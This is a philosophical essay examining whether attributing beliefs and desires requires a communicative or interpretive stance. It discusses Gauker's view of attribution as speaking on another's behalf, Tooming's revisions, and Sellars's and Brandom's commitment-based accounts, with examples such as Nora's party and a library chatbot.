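# Whether attributing beliefs and desires requires a communicative or interpretive stance

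## What is at issue when we say that someone believes or wants something

People explain, predict and discuss one another by saying what someone believes or wants. Such a statement, or the judgement behind it, is an attribution. The attributor is the person who makes it, and the subject is the person credited with the belief or desire. People make attributions so easily that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* remarks, one could be forgiven for not noticing that they raise any philosophical issues. One such issue is whether an attributor only needs to find out a fact about the subject, as one might find out her height, or must also take a stance towards her, such as speaking for her or interpreting her as a rational agent.

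Suppose Nora leaves home at half past three for a party that starts at five, and her brother says, "She thinks it starts at four."

Nora's brother could be doing several things when he says this. He may be explaining why she left so early, or predicting that she will arrive before the hosts are ready. If he is with friends who are trying to work out when the party starts, he may instead be giving Nora's answer because she is not there to give it.

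One can also ask what makes the remark correct. Something must make it true that Nora thinks the party starts at four rather than five. It might be a state of her brain, her readiness to act and speak in certain ways, or the fact that this interpretation makes better sense of everything she does.

One can also ask how her brother knows. People usually know such things because the subject has told them. *Learning Belief from Assertion*, a paper on this way of knowing, argues that whoever attributes a belief takes the subject to be "deliberatively related" to it, which roughly means that she holds it as her own answer to a question she could think over. Philosophers have also asked how an observer could know this when starting with no knowledge of what the subject thinks or means. As Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David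 Lewis imagined in 1974 an observer who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson, who named this problem "radical interpretation" in a 1973 article, allowed his interpreter only the facts about behaviour. If only behaviour could ever bear on what someone believes, two beings who would behave alike in every circumstance could not differ in their beliefs, whereas Lewis's version leaves open whether they could.

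Philosophers disagree about how far answering one of these questions settles another. Stainton (1997), in *The Deflation of Belief States*, doubts that an analysis of the meaning of "believes that", even if someone could produce one, would have straightforward implications for what belief is. Christopher Gauker takes nearly the opposite view. According to a *Review of "Words Without Meaning"*, Gauker's book, he argues that a complete account of the role of belief attributions should be enough for a theory of belief. If Gauker is right, finding out what people do with remarks like the one about Nora would provide most of what we need to explain her belief, whereas if Stainton is right, the nature of her belief would remain an open question.

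### Propositions, attitudes and direction of fit

The words after "that" in "Nora thinks that the party starts at four" express a proposition, something that can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition because they mean the same thing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). A propositional attitude is a state such as belief, desire, hope or fear that a person has towards a proposition. Nora may believe that the party starts at four while the hosts fear that it does. Attributions of desire often lack a "that"-clause, as in "Nora wants to dance". Many philosophers read these too as relating the subject to a proposition (that she dances), though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* notes that such readings are controversial.

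An observer learns little from knowing which proposition is involved without also knowing whether the system believes it or wants it to be true. Chalmers points out that it matters a great deal whether a system believes that an earthquake or a war has occurred or has that outcome as a goal.

Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Sobel and Copp (2001) quote the passage in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. If the shopper's purchases don't match his list, and nothing else is wrong, the mistake is in what he did. If they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, by altering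 his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. If a party starts at five, Nora is wrong to believe that it starts at four, but she isn't mistaken if she merely wants it to start then. Assertions and orders differ in the same way. If a door is open, someone who asserts that it is shut is wrong, but someone who orders another person to shut it is not.

Turning this contrast into a definition is harder. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring the thing about. Sobel and Copp object that this fails on either reading of "perception". If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, Smith has used belief to define belief. If it means only that the road looks wet, the definition gives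 wrong results, because an experienced driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop thinking that it is dry. Some desires don't fit the definition either. A fair-weather fan stops rooting for her team once it starts to lose, though she really did want it to win until then.

Other philosophers put the contrast in terms of what ought to happen: beliefs should change to fit the world, and the world should change to fit desires. They then have to explain how the truth of a belief differs from the satisfaction of a desire, and Sobel and Copp object that the metaphor was supposed to explain this very difference. The objections don't undermine Anscombe's two lists as a description, but they do mean that an account of attribution cannot treat direction of fit as a finished theory of what belief and desire are.

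### Two features that any account must explain

An attribution of belief can be true even when its "that"-clause is false. Nora's brother is right that she thinks the party starts at four, even though it starts at five. Psychologists have extensively studied this ability to attribute false beliefs to others. *Assertion and false-belief attribution* (2010) describes it as "the hallmark of a representational theory of mind", which is the understanding that people act on how they take things to be.

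The feature is easy to state for remarks about others but odder in the first person. Nora can hardly say, "I believe that the party starts at four, but it starts at five." On a view that the philosopher Wolfgang Freitag sets out, "He believes that p" is a report about a person, while "I believe that p" is a hesitant assertion of p itself, not a report about anyone. If so, we use the same verb for two quite different acts. A theory on which people who attribute beliefs put forward claims in another's place makes the two acts more alike, but it then has to explain how Nora's brother can speak correctly when the claim he puts forward for her is false.

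The other feature is that replacing one name of a thing by another name of the same thing can turn a true attribution into a false one. Philosophers call it referential opacity. Oedipus, in the Greek legend, married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. Now consider this inference:

- Jocasta is Oedipus's mother.
- Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta.
- So Oedipus wanted to marry his mother.

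Both premises are true, but Oedipus would have rejected the conclusion. The same inference does work for marrying, since he married his mother when he married Jocasta, whatever he knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives a parallel inference about Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, who does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman.

Her case also shows why we cannot simply accept the strange conclusion. Lois sincerely accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, if people believe what they sincerely accept, and swapping the names never changes whether a belief report is true, then Lois believes a proposition and its negation. That would make her irrational, but she only lacks the information that Superman is Clark Kent. The logician Gottlob Frege, who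 raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that a name in the "that"-clause of a belief report stands for a way of thinking of the person instead of for the person.

Frege's answer runs into difficulty with ordinary pronouns. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." This may well be true, even though the word "I" doesn't show how Alice thinks of him. People who attribute beliefs and desires therefore sometimes choose words to suit their own purposes and their listeners'. This is why even "Oedipus wanted to marry his mother" can be read as true, since the woman he wanted to marry was in fact his mother. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading (about the thing), and they call the reading Oedipus would reject *de dicto* (about what is said). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* applies the same distinction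 to expressions unrelated to minds, such as "it is necessary that".

Opacity can occur in sentences that are not about anyone's mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from W. V. Quine, "Giorgione was so-called because of his size." The sentence is true, but it becomes false if "Giorgione" is replaced with the painter's other name, "Barbarelli", because "so-called" refers to the name itself. A philosopher who thinks attribution is related to quotation can therefore offer an explanation of opacity too, so opacity alone does not settle whether attributors are describing something inside the subject's head.

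### The common view and its rivals

Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, use this example to introduce what is probably the most common view of attribution. On this view, beliefs and desires are posits. Nobody observes them directly, but people suppose that they exist in order to explain and predict what they do observe. As a rough rule, someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will, other things equal, perform that action.

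The view is appealing partly because it answers all the questions about Nora at once. Her brother is offering a hypothesis about an inner cause, he is correct if the cause is there, and he knows about it by inferring it from her behaviour, including what she has told him. A drawback is that posited things can turn out not to exist. This happened with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought combustion released, and some philosophers, known as eliminativists, expect it to happen with beliefs. Gauker calls the common view the postulationist conception and argues against it in favour of his own account.

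On the communicative conception, to attribute a belief is to assert something in the subject's place, and to attribute a desire is to issue a command or request in the subject's place. On accounts built on commitments, the attributor keeps track of what the subject has become answerable for by asserting things, including what follows from those assertions. Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them, given one's behaviour and situation. Daniel Dennett's version rests on the "intentional stance", his name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role among inputs, other states and behaviour. For representationalists, believing something requires an inner representation with the right content and the right role. For dispositionalists, believing something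 is being disposed to act, react and reason in the ways typical of that belief.

Some of these positions can be held together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Jerry Fodor as both a functionalist and a representationalist, and treats functionalism as compatible with Dennett's interpretivism.

### Three things that "attribution requires a stance" can mean

Someone who says that attributing a belief requires a communicative or interpretive stance may have any of these claims in mind:

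- (a) The attributor must take up a certain attitude to the subject, for instance by speaking in her place or by treating her as rational.
- (b) The attribution is true only relative to such an attitude.
- (c) The subject must itself be able to communicate.

Claim (a) concerns what attributors do, and it can be true even if (b) is false. A juror has to take up a special role to give a verdict, but whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on that role. Similarly, Nora's brother might be able to attribute a belief to her only by speaking for her, even though a plain fact about Nora makes the attribution true. Gauker's conception involves (a) by definition. Whether it also involves (c) depends on whether one can speak on behalf of a creature that could never have spoken for itself.

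Interpretivism fits most naturally with (b), which comes in a weaker and a stronger form. Interpretivists usually tie belief to what an interpreter could correctly say, so a castaway whom nobody interprets still has beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett and Davidson also accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a subject equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. In such a case, the subject has a particular belief on one interpretation and lacks it on the other.

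Interpretivists disagree about (c). Davidson argued that belief requires language, which excludes infants and animals. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would have beliefs, though it says nothing to anyone. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that most theories, like Dennett's, allow belief without language, since a creature without language might be disposed to act as if there were food behind a screen, or might represent the food internally. One can also give language a large role in human belief without accepting (c). Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues against the widely accepted view that words get their meaning from prior thoughts. He derives the contents of beliefs from perceptions, dispositions to act, and the meanings of words in the believer's linguistic community. He adds "if any" to the mention of a community, which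 allows for believers who have none.

Functionalists and representationalists can reject all three claims. They may grant that people usually find out what others believe by assuming that those others are fairly rational, but they will treat this as a method of discovery that brain scans or other evidence might one day replace.

### A machine example

Machines have long served as test cases. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, much of the classic literature credited thermostats and chess computers with beliefs only on a strongly dispositionalist theory or in a derivative sense. They think large language models challenge this assumption. These models, the basis of today's chatbots, are neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue text. Chalmers avoids some of the dispute by using a broader notion, "generalized propositional attitudes", on which even a thermostat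 may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. But people ordinarily use the words "thinks" and "wants", and they apply them to chatbots too.

Suppose a library offers visitors a chatbot that runs on a language model. This morning the library changed its opening hours. A visitor asks when it closes, and the chatbot replies, "The library closes at six," which was true until yesterday. A librarian reads the exchange and tells a colleague, "The chatbot thinks we close at six."

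## Attribution as speaking on another's behalf

Messengers are the simplest cases for Christopher Gauker's communicative conception. In *Words Without Meaning* (2003), he holds that attributing a belief or desire to someone is, at least in the paradigm case, speaking on her behalf. To say that Mary believes it is raining is to assert, for Mary, "It is raining", and to say that she wants her friend to pass his exams is to request, for her, that he pass them. People do this, in his words, "to extend the range of participation in conversation", so that someone who is absent or silent can still contribute through others.

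"On her behalf" means in her place. A shareholder who can't attend a meeting may send a proxy, whose vote counts as the shareholder's even if the proxy would personally have voted the other way. Nora's brother does something similar when he says, "She thinks it starts at four." He enters a claim into the conversation as hers without making it his own. The conception can therefore allow for true attributions of false beliefs. Since the party starts at five, the brother would be wrong to assert in his own name that it starts at four, but he can be right to assert it in Nora's. It is difficult to say what makes him right, and most of the objections to Gauker's view concern this difficulty.

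### Assertion without belief

An account that explains belief through assertion should not also explain assertion through belief, as many philosophers do. On what Gauker calls the received view, the main function of language is to let speakers reveal their thoughts to hearers, and the thought that an assertion reveals is a belief. If Gauker accepted this view, his account would be circular, because attributing a belief would be doing for another person what people do when they express their beliefs.

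He starts instead from the norms of a language. On his account, to assert is to utter a declarative sentence while subject to those norms. He makes exceptions for plays, poetry and obvious jokes. An actor who announces that the castle is on fire has uttered a declarative sentence, but the audience can't fault him for saying so when there is no fire.

According to Weatherson's (2003) review of *Words Without Meaning*, Gauker's main norm for assertion is that speakers should say things such that others who act in accord with them, and with what else people have said, will achieve their goals. If some friends want to reach a party on time, "The party starts at five" is a good thing for one of them to say, because leaving at half past four accords with it and gets them there on time. Gauker defines the context of a conversation as the smallest set of sentences such that every course of action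 in accord with the set is a good way of reaching the conversation's goal. Speakers follow the norm by saying things that belong to the context. Assertibility in this sense plays much of the role in his theory that truth plays in others. He defines a valid argument as one that preserves assertibility in every context.

The definition mentions neither beliefs nor meanings, but it relies heavily on the idea that an action can be in accord with a sentence. Weatherson objects that Gauker doesn't explain this idea enough. Defenders of the received view can say that leaving at half past four accords with the sentence because it accords with the proposition the sentence expresses. Gauker needs another explanation, and whatever he uses to connect sentences with actions may turn out to play the same role as meanings. He must also explain how anyone learns which actions accord with which sentences.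 Weatherson adds that Gauker's earlier book, *Thinking Out Loud* (1994), addresses some of these questions. The gap is serious for a theory of language, but less so for a theory of attribution, which could borrow a different account of assertion as long as that account didn't rely on belief.

A similar circle would arise if hearers had to work out what a speaker believes or wants before they could understand an assertion or a request. The philosopher Uku Tooming, whose doctoral thesis defends a revised form of Gauker's conception, denies that they must. In *The Communicative Significance of Beliefs and Desires*, Tooming (2014) points to several theories of communication that don't require hearers to attribute beliefs. On Richard Breheny's theory, basic communication requires only that people can attend together to a shared situation. On Ruth Millikan's, hearers can rely on conventional links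 between words and what the words stand for. On Tad Zawidzki's, they can rely on shared expectations about what it is proper to say in a given situation.

Tooming also appeals to research on autistic people, some of whom converse well but have difficulty saying what others believe. This evidence is weaker than he thinks. As he notes, some autistic people pass explicit false-belief tasks, and autistic speakers often have trouble with metaphor, irony and switching between "I" and "you", so the research doesn't cleanly separate understanding speech from attributing beliefs. His fallback position doesn't depend on this research. If the words "assertion" and "request" already imply beliefs and desires, he is willing to speak of "quasi-assertions" and "quasi-requests" instead. Hearers can agree with or endorse these without attributing any attitude to the speaker, which is all the communicative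 conception requires.

### The builders and the silent witness

Gauker illustrates his view with a story about a tribe building a house. Balam, one of the builders, wants some rope and orders his assistant Namu to get it. Namu tells the keeper of the supplies that Balam wants some rope. In saying this he passes on Balam's order, and the keeper can comply or refuse as if Balam had come in person. On another occasion Namu needs to find out where the logs are. Hanul, who leads the loggers, tells him the logs are at the south fork of the river. Namu returns and tells the builders that Hanul thinks the logs are at the south fork, which gives them Hanul's answer to their question.

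The two stories describe a use for "wants" and "thinks" that has little to do with explaining or predicting behaviour. They don't yet distinguish believing from asserting, since Namu could equally have reported that Balam ordered rope and that Hanul said where the logs were. Tooming considers the suspicion that "thinks" is only a hedge in such cases, as "I believe" often is. Gauker answers that attributions of belief began in situations like these but have since become partly independent of what people say. People can hold beliefs they have never voiced and, when they lie, assert things they don't believe.

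His case of Bosok, a witness who never spoke, goes further, because Bosok made no assertion for a messenger to carry. Similarly, suppose a woman at her kitchen window watches a van back into her neighbour's fence and mentions it to no one. The neighbour later blames the wind, and her husband, who was standing behind her at the time, says, "She thinks a van hit it." He isn't repeating anything she said, so if he is asserting something in her place, he must have some other basis for doing so.

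Tooming thinks the best reason to accept that Nora's brother is asserting something in her place, and not simply describing her, is how people respond. When he says, "She thinks it starts at four," a friend may answer, "No, five." The friend is rejecting the claim that it starts at four, not denying that Nora believes it, so he treats her brother as having made that claim on her behalf. People agree or disagree with attributed beliefs, and endorse or disapprove of attributed desires, in the same way that they respond to assertions and requests. We would expect this if attributing a belief were a way of asserting.

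The argument gives Gauker some support, but other views can explain the same responses. If someone says, "My watch shows four," a friend may also answer, "No, it's five," without denying that the watch shows four, yet nobody has asserted anything on the watch's behalf. Perhaps hearers simply respond to the proposition they care about when a remark brings it up.

### Two rules that Gauker rejects

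Gauker rejects the simple rule that people may assert something on a person's behalf when she has already asserted it inwardly, by saying the sentence to herself. In Weatherson's example, one may say that Harry believes tech stocks are good investments even if he has never made an "inner assertion" to that effect. The rule would leave out much of what people ordinarily count as belief. Nora surely thinks that her hosts' house has a roof, though she has probably never said so to herself. The rule would also turn every attribution into a report of a hidden event inside the subject, which is the view Gauker wants to replace.

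The other candidate is that people may speak for someone whenever she would say the same thing if she were present. Harry is a counterexample to this too, because he may habitually keep his investment ideas to himself. He would then say nothing about tech stocks if he joined the conversation, even though he believes they are good investments. Conversely, a guest might praise any meal her host served, even one she believed was bad. Changing the rule to cover only what Harry would say if he were willing to talk and sincere would make it circular, because being sincere means saying what one believes, and belief is what the rule was meant to explain.

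Tooming notices some tension between this rejection and Gauker's account of how people know their own minds, in which a person's willingness to assert something is a good guide to whether they believe it. The two claims are consistent, just as a fever can be a good guide to infection without being the same thing as an infection. But doctors can explain why fever indicates infection, and Gauker still needs to explain why willingness to assert something indicates belief.

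### What makes it right to speak for someone

According to Gauker, an assertion made on another's behalf must be relevant to the conversation, like any other assertion. The grounds for making it also include what happened around the person. Because a van hit the fence in daylight, a few metres from where the woman was standing with her eyes open, her husband may assert this on her behalf without knowing anything about the workings of her mind.

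Circumstances alone cannot determine which beliefs to attribute, though, because people overlook things that happen in front of them. If Nora's invitation said "five o'clock" in large print, but she read it carelessly and left home at half past three, her brother should say that she thinks the party starts at four. An attributor therefore has to weigh a person's surroundings against what she says and does, and the conception needs an account of how to do this. Weatherson complains that Gauker never gives a complete positive account of when one may speak for another.

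Other accounts are arguably incomplete too. Functionalists, for example, have never written out in full the causal role that makes a state the belief that a party starts at four. But they can say that facts about causes and effects would settle the matter. Gauker has ruled out inner sentences and dispositions to assert, so it is harder to see what kind of fact could settle the difficult cases on his account.

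Gauker accepts that some questions about what a person believes have no determinate answer. He also uses the lottery puzzle, which shows how hard it can be to say what someone believes even when nothing about her is hidden. If Nora holds one of a thousand tickets in a fair lottery, it seems right to say that she thinks her ticket will lose. She has the same reason to think this about every other ticket, yet she also thinks that one of them will win. Her beliefs cannot all be true, although she has made no obvious mistake. If attribution is a conversational act, it may matter what the conversation is about. When friends are discussing whether Nora can afford a new car, one of them could properly assert on her behalf that she isn't going to win. If they are discussing whether she should throw her ticket away, the same assertion would be misleading. There may then be no answer to what she believes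 apart from any conversation. Someone who thinks of beliefs as inner states will probably say that Nora is highly confident that each ticket will lose, and that "thinks" is too crude a word for this. This reply also explains why ordinary speakers hesitate, so the puzzle doesn't favour Gauker over his opponents.

Tooming develops the complaint about missing grounds into an argument against Gauker's original version of the conception. He imagines a community that lacks the concepts of belief and desire and asks what need they would meet, a method similar to one that the philosophers Edward Craig and Bernard Williams applied to other concepts. The community's members already make assertions and requests and report one another's. Gauker's account suggests that they might also want to talk of beliefs and desires when the reporter doesn't regard the speaker as an authority, or when the subject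 hasn't said anything.

Tooming thinks that doubts about authority create no need for a new word. If a child orders her parents to bring ice cream, they can report that she ordered it and add that she is only a child. Saying instead that she "wants" ice cream would, if anything, obscure that she gave an order. Tooming grants that a community that punished unauthorised speech might find a special word useful, but this would not explain the concepts people actually have.

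When the subject has said nothing, people could still say what she would assert if someone asked her. Gauker can object that this isn't enough, since Harry would not assert what he believes. Tooming asks on what grounds anyone may then assert it for him. He says Gauker offers no suggestions about this, which is too strong because it overlooks the part that surrounding events play, but the question is still a good one. Suppose people may speak for Harry only if he agrees with what they say. If he has agreed, they can just report that he did. If he merely would agree, there should be a reason, and the natural one is that he believes it. Tooming concludes that a person's belief explains why it is right to assert something on her behalf, whereas on Gauker's account, having the belief is nothing more than its being right to assert it for her.

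Tooming doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, and he concedes that the concepts of belief and desire might have as limited a role as Gauker gives them. Languages also contain plenty of words that their speakers could do without. The argument is more persuasive as a demand for grounds, which matches Weatherson's complaint, than as a claim about why people would coin a new word.

Gauker was one of the examiners when Tooming defended the thesis at the University of Tartu in September 2014. He returned to the subject in *Belief Attribution as Indirect Communication* (2020). In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (2025), Gauker examines how Wilfrid Sellars and Donald Davidson explained the meanings of words. He argues that when Davidson tries to explain how each speaker understands her own language, his theory seems to dissolve into "a formless theory of interpretation". Critics of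 the communicative conception could raise a similar objection to its account of when one person may speak for another.

### From attributing beliefs to having them

Gauker draws conclusions about what beliefs are from how people attribute them. He argues that belief is a special case because, as Weatherson puts it, we have "little access to the nature of beliefs and desires" other than by examining how people attribute them. He therefore doesn't rely on the general principle that explaining how people talk about a thing explains the thing itself. That principle would be hard to defend, since a full account of how people use the word "gold" could leave out that gold is a chemical element.

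Gauker thinks attributions of belief have a use in conversation, and that when someone makes one properly, it is as assertible as anything else people say. He doesn't conclude, as eliminativists do, that there are no beliefs. Eliminativists compare beliefs to phlogiston because they take attributions to be parts of a failed theory, whereas Gauker thinks they were never parts of a theory.

His step from attribution to belief is sound if belief is like being offside in football. Someone who knows exactly when a referee ought to call a player offside knows everything about what being offside is, and nobody would look for it inside the player's body. If belief is more like gold, there may be facts about it that the practice of attributing beliefs doesn't reveal.

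Many philosophers think we have another way to learn about beliefs. People seem to explain and predict actions by citing beliefs, and from this we can learn what beliefs do and therefore something about what they are. Gauker disputes how well such explanations and predictions work, and his step from attribution to belief depends on his being right about this. Even if he is right, his conclusion may not follow, because beliefs could have a nature that goes beyond our talk about them when we have no other way to examine them.

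The step also makes the missing rule more damaging. On Gauker's view, there is nothing more to a person's having a belief than the correctness of attributing it to her. He therefore can't leave the question of when an attribution is correct to another theory, as a theory of attribution otherwise could. Wherever his account doesn't determine whether one may speak for someone, it also doesn't determine what she believes. He could accept this in a few borderline cases like the lottery, but hardly in Harry's case.

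### Attributions inside longer sentences

When Nora's brother says, "If Nora thinks it starts at four, she'll be early," he asserts nothing on her behalf, and he may have no idea what she thinks. But "Nora thinks it starts at four" has to mean the same in this sentence as it does on its own, because the conditional and the plain attribution together imply that she will be early. In the 1960s Peter Geach raised this kind of objection against philosophers who explained the meaning of certain words by the acts people perform in using them, and he credited the underlying point to Frege.

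Negation raises a similar problem. "Nora doesn't think the party starts at four" often means that she thinks it starts at some other time, and one can then treat the speaker as asserting on Nora's behalf that it doesn't start at four. But the sentence can also be true because Nora has never heard of the party, in which case the speaker has nothing to assert on her behalf.

Gauker could answer both problems by separating the act of speaking for Nora from the condition under which it is correct. "Nora thinks it starts at four" would be assertible when one may assert on her behalf that it starts at four, and its negation when one may not. Someone who begins a sentence with "if Nora thinks" would be supposing that the condition holds, without speaking for her. This would fit the rest of his theory of language, which explains logical words by when sentences containing them are assertible. Weatherson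 isn't persuaded by the larger programme but thinks the book does quite well at extending the theory to reports of attitudes.

Nested attributions are fairly easy to explain this way. When Nora's brother says, "Tom thinks that Nora thinks it starts at four," he is saying on Tom's behalf something that Tom would be saying on Nora's behalf. Similarly, a clerk can read out one witness's statement about what another witness said.

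The answer to Geach's objection has a drawback. It makes the meaning of an attribution come from the condition under which one may speak for the subject, so actually speaking for her is only one of the things people can do with the sentence. The theory can therefore explain "if", "not" and the rest only to the extent that it can state this condition, and its statement of the condition is incomplete.

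Attitudes other than belief and desire fit the conception to varying degrees. Wondering fits easily, because to say that Nora wonders when the party starts could be to ask on her behalf when it starts. Fear is harder to fit. One could treat "Nora fears that it will rain" as saying on her behalf that it may rain and wishing on her behalf that it won't, but this would be equally appropriate if she mildly preferred dry weather and wasn't afraid of anything. Hope has the same problem, since a person can want something and think it possible without hoping for it. When Nora's brother says that she regrets missing the party, he also commits himself to the claim that she missed it, so he isn't speaking only for her. If he says that she is imagining a party on the moon, it is unclear what he could be asserting or requesting on her behalf.

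### Desires that ask nothing of anyone

Weatherson thinks that attributions of desire are a particular problem, and he uses himself as the example. Someone could truly say that Brian wants to play baseball for the Boston Red Sox without commanding or requesting anything on his behalf, such as asking the team to sign him. Brian himself may never have thought of asking. A wish for world peace raises the same difficulty, because there is nobody in particular to ask.

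Gauker's earlier book contains part of a reply. People sometimes address assertions and commands to themselves, as when someone tells himself to behave better, and Tooming notes that Gauker also recognises commands that don't seriously call on anyone to do anything. But if "Let Brian play for the Red Sox" doesn't call on anyone to do anything, it is closer to a wish than to a command. Calling it a command on Brian's behalf seems to save the theory by broadening the meaning of "command".

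Tooming amends the account differently, replacing requests with evaluative claims of the form "It should be the case that p". For this he cites Van Cleave and Gauker's *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks* (2010), which connects talk of desire with commanding. On this view, to say that someone wants peace is to claim on her behalf that there should be peace. This claim needs no addressee, but hearers can still endorse or disapprove of it.

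The amendment brings attributions of desire uncomfortably close to attributions of belief. "Brian should play for the Red Sox" is a declarative sentence, and on many views someone who asserts it can be mistaken. In that respect it resembles the detective's list in Anscombe's example, which is wrong if it doesn't match what the shopper buys, whereas a desire resembles the shopper's own list. People also want things they think should not happen. A gambler trying to quit may badly want to place a bet, but he would protest if a friend claimed on his behalf that he should place it.

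Tooming also thinks that when we attribute a desire to someone, we say something about her own satisfaction. He again imagines a community without the concept of desire, whose members make requests and can recognise when someone is pleased or frustrated. They can tell from what a person says, her expression and how she behaves over time, without a theory of inner states. Sooner or later they will meet someone who requests a thing and is not at all satisfied when she gets it, and someone else who would take pleasure in a thing she has never requested. Tooming suggests that people need the concept of desire to deal with this mismatch between requests and pleasures. To attribute a desire is still to make a request or an evaluative claim on someone's behalf, but it also raises the question of whether she would be satisfied if the desire were fulfilled.

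This handles the Red Sox case better than Gauker's original version does. Brian has made no request, but he would presumably be delighted to play for the team, which gives others a ground for speaking on his behalf. The gambler is still a problem if placing the bet would only make him miserable. So is a dying man who wants his niece to have his house, since he won't be alive to be pleased when she gets it.

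The dying man's desire is easier to explain on a theory that leaves out speech altogether. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies considers two ways of reducing desire to pleasure. On the first, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased about it when one believes it is so. On the second, which Smithies prefers, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. The dying man can enjoy imagining his niece in the house, whether or not he lives to see it.

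Tooming makes a matching change to the account of belief. He thinks people need the concept of belief when a person's dispositions conflict with what she asserts. For example, a man may insist that the ice on a pond is safe but always walk round the pond, even when he is late. If his neighbours only passed on his words, they would tell others that the ice is safe. With the concept of belief, they can say that he doesn't really think it is safe.

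More generally, Tooming holds that attributions of belief and desire must rest on facts about a person's behaviour and well-being, and that these facts also constitute the nature of beliefs and desires. This supplies the grounds that Gauker's version lacked, but it weakens the connection between having a belief and being someone for whom others can speak. If the man's conduct around the pond makes it true that he thinks the ice is unsafe, it would be true even if nobody ever spoke for him. Tooming still maintains that anyone who attributes this belief to the man is speaking for him. A dispositionalist can accept the same facts about his conduct and regard speaking for him as optional once people know what he believes.

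## Attribution as keeping track of commitments

Several philosophers agree with Gauker that we should explain belief by starting from speech, but they think that someone who attributes a belief records or enforces what a person has to answer for, without speaking in her place. Similarly, a bookkeeper can record that Nora owes the caterer fifty pounds, and a friend can tell her to settle the bill, without either of them paying it on her behalf.

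### Jones and the invention of thoughts

Much of this work goes back to a story that Wilfrid Sellars told in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". According to *Wilfrid Sellars’s “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument*, he first presented the essay as three lectures at the University of London in 1956. Sellars imagines ancestors who talk only about public things, such as rocks, weather and what people do. They can say what someone would do if circumstances were different, so they can call a person hot-tempered. They can also say what an utterance means or whether it is true, but they have no words for thoughts.

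One of them, a genius named Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. A woman who silently fetches a ladder and gets a ball off the roof acts as sensibly as one who talks herself through the job. Jones proposes that inner episodes lie behind the conduct of both women, and he models them on speech. Like utterances, they are about things, can be true or false, and can follow from one another. But Jones doesn't suppose that anyone has a hidden tongue or makes silent sounds. He teaches his neighbours to apply the theory to one another, and eventually they learn to say what they themselves are thinking without first observing their own behaviour.

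This last step matters because people don't seem to infer their own thoughts. Sellars can reply that people may first posit something and later come to report it directly. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone identified it through a telescope.

Sellars, like Gauker, thinks people can understand speech before they have any concept of thought. But Sellars's Jones posits thoughts as inner causes to explain behaviour, and Gauker rejects this postulationist conception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls Sellars's theory of thinking "proto-functionalist". Roughly, an episode is the thought that it is raining because its role in a person's thinking resembles the role of "It is raining" in her speech. One can therefore model belief on assertion and still hold the common view of attribution.

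In the same essay, Sellars also says that when we call a state knowledge we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not describing it. This emphasizes justification rather than inner causes. Robert Brandom, who later wrote a study guide to the essay, based a theory of language and belief on the idea.

### Brandom's scorekeepers

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom treats an assertion as a move that changes what people may demand of one another. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it. She has to defend it if someone reasonably challenges her, and she permits others to repeat it on her authority. She can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, because entitlement depends on whether she has good enough reason for the claim. Two claims are incompatible, in Brandom's sense, if being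 committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.

Everyone in a conversation keeps track of these commitments and entitlements, both their own and other people's. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, adapting David Lewis's comparison of conversation to baseball. There is no official score, and participants' scores often differ because each works out what follows from a remark partly from premises that the others may not accept.

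Suppose that Nora is now at the party and says, "The cake on the table has no nuts in it." One of the hosts told her so. Her brother watched their aunt Vera bake that cake with almonds, but he hasn't said anything yet. His score for the two of them looks like this:

| Claim | Nora | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| The cake on the table has no nuts in it. | Committed, because she said so; entitled, because a host told her | Not committed |
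| A guest with a nut allergy can safely eat it. | Committed, because it follows from what she said; entitled for the same reason as before | Not committed |
| The cake on the table is Vera's almond cake. | Not committed | Committed; entitled, because he watched Vera bake it |

Her brother can put the first entry in Nora's terms, as "Nora believes that the cake on the table has no nuts in it", or in his own, as "Nora believes of Vera's almond cake that it has no nuts in it". Nora would reject the words "Vera's almond cake", but he isn't claiming that she would use them. In the second report, he attributes the claim about nuts to her and takes responsibility himself for identifying the cake. Brandom uses this difference to explain the *de dicto* and *de re* readings that made the sentence about Oedipus ambiguous.

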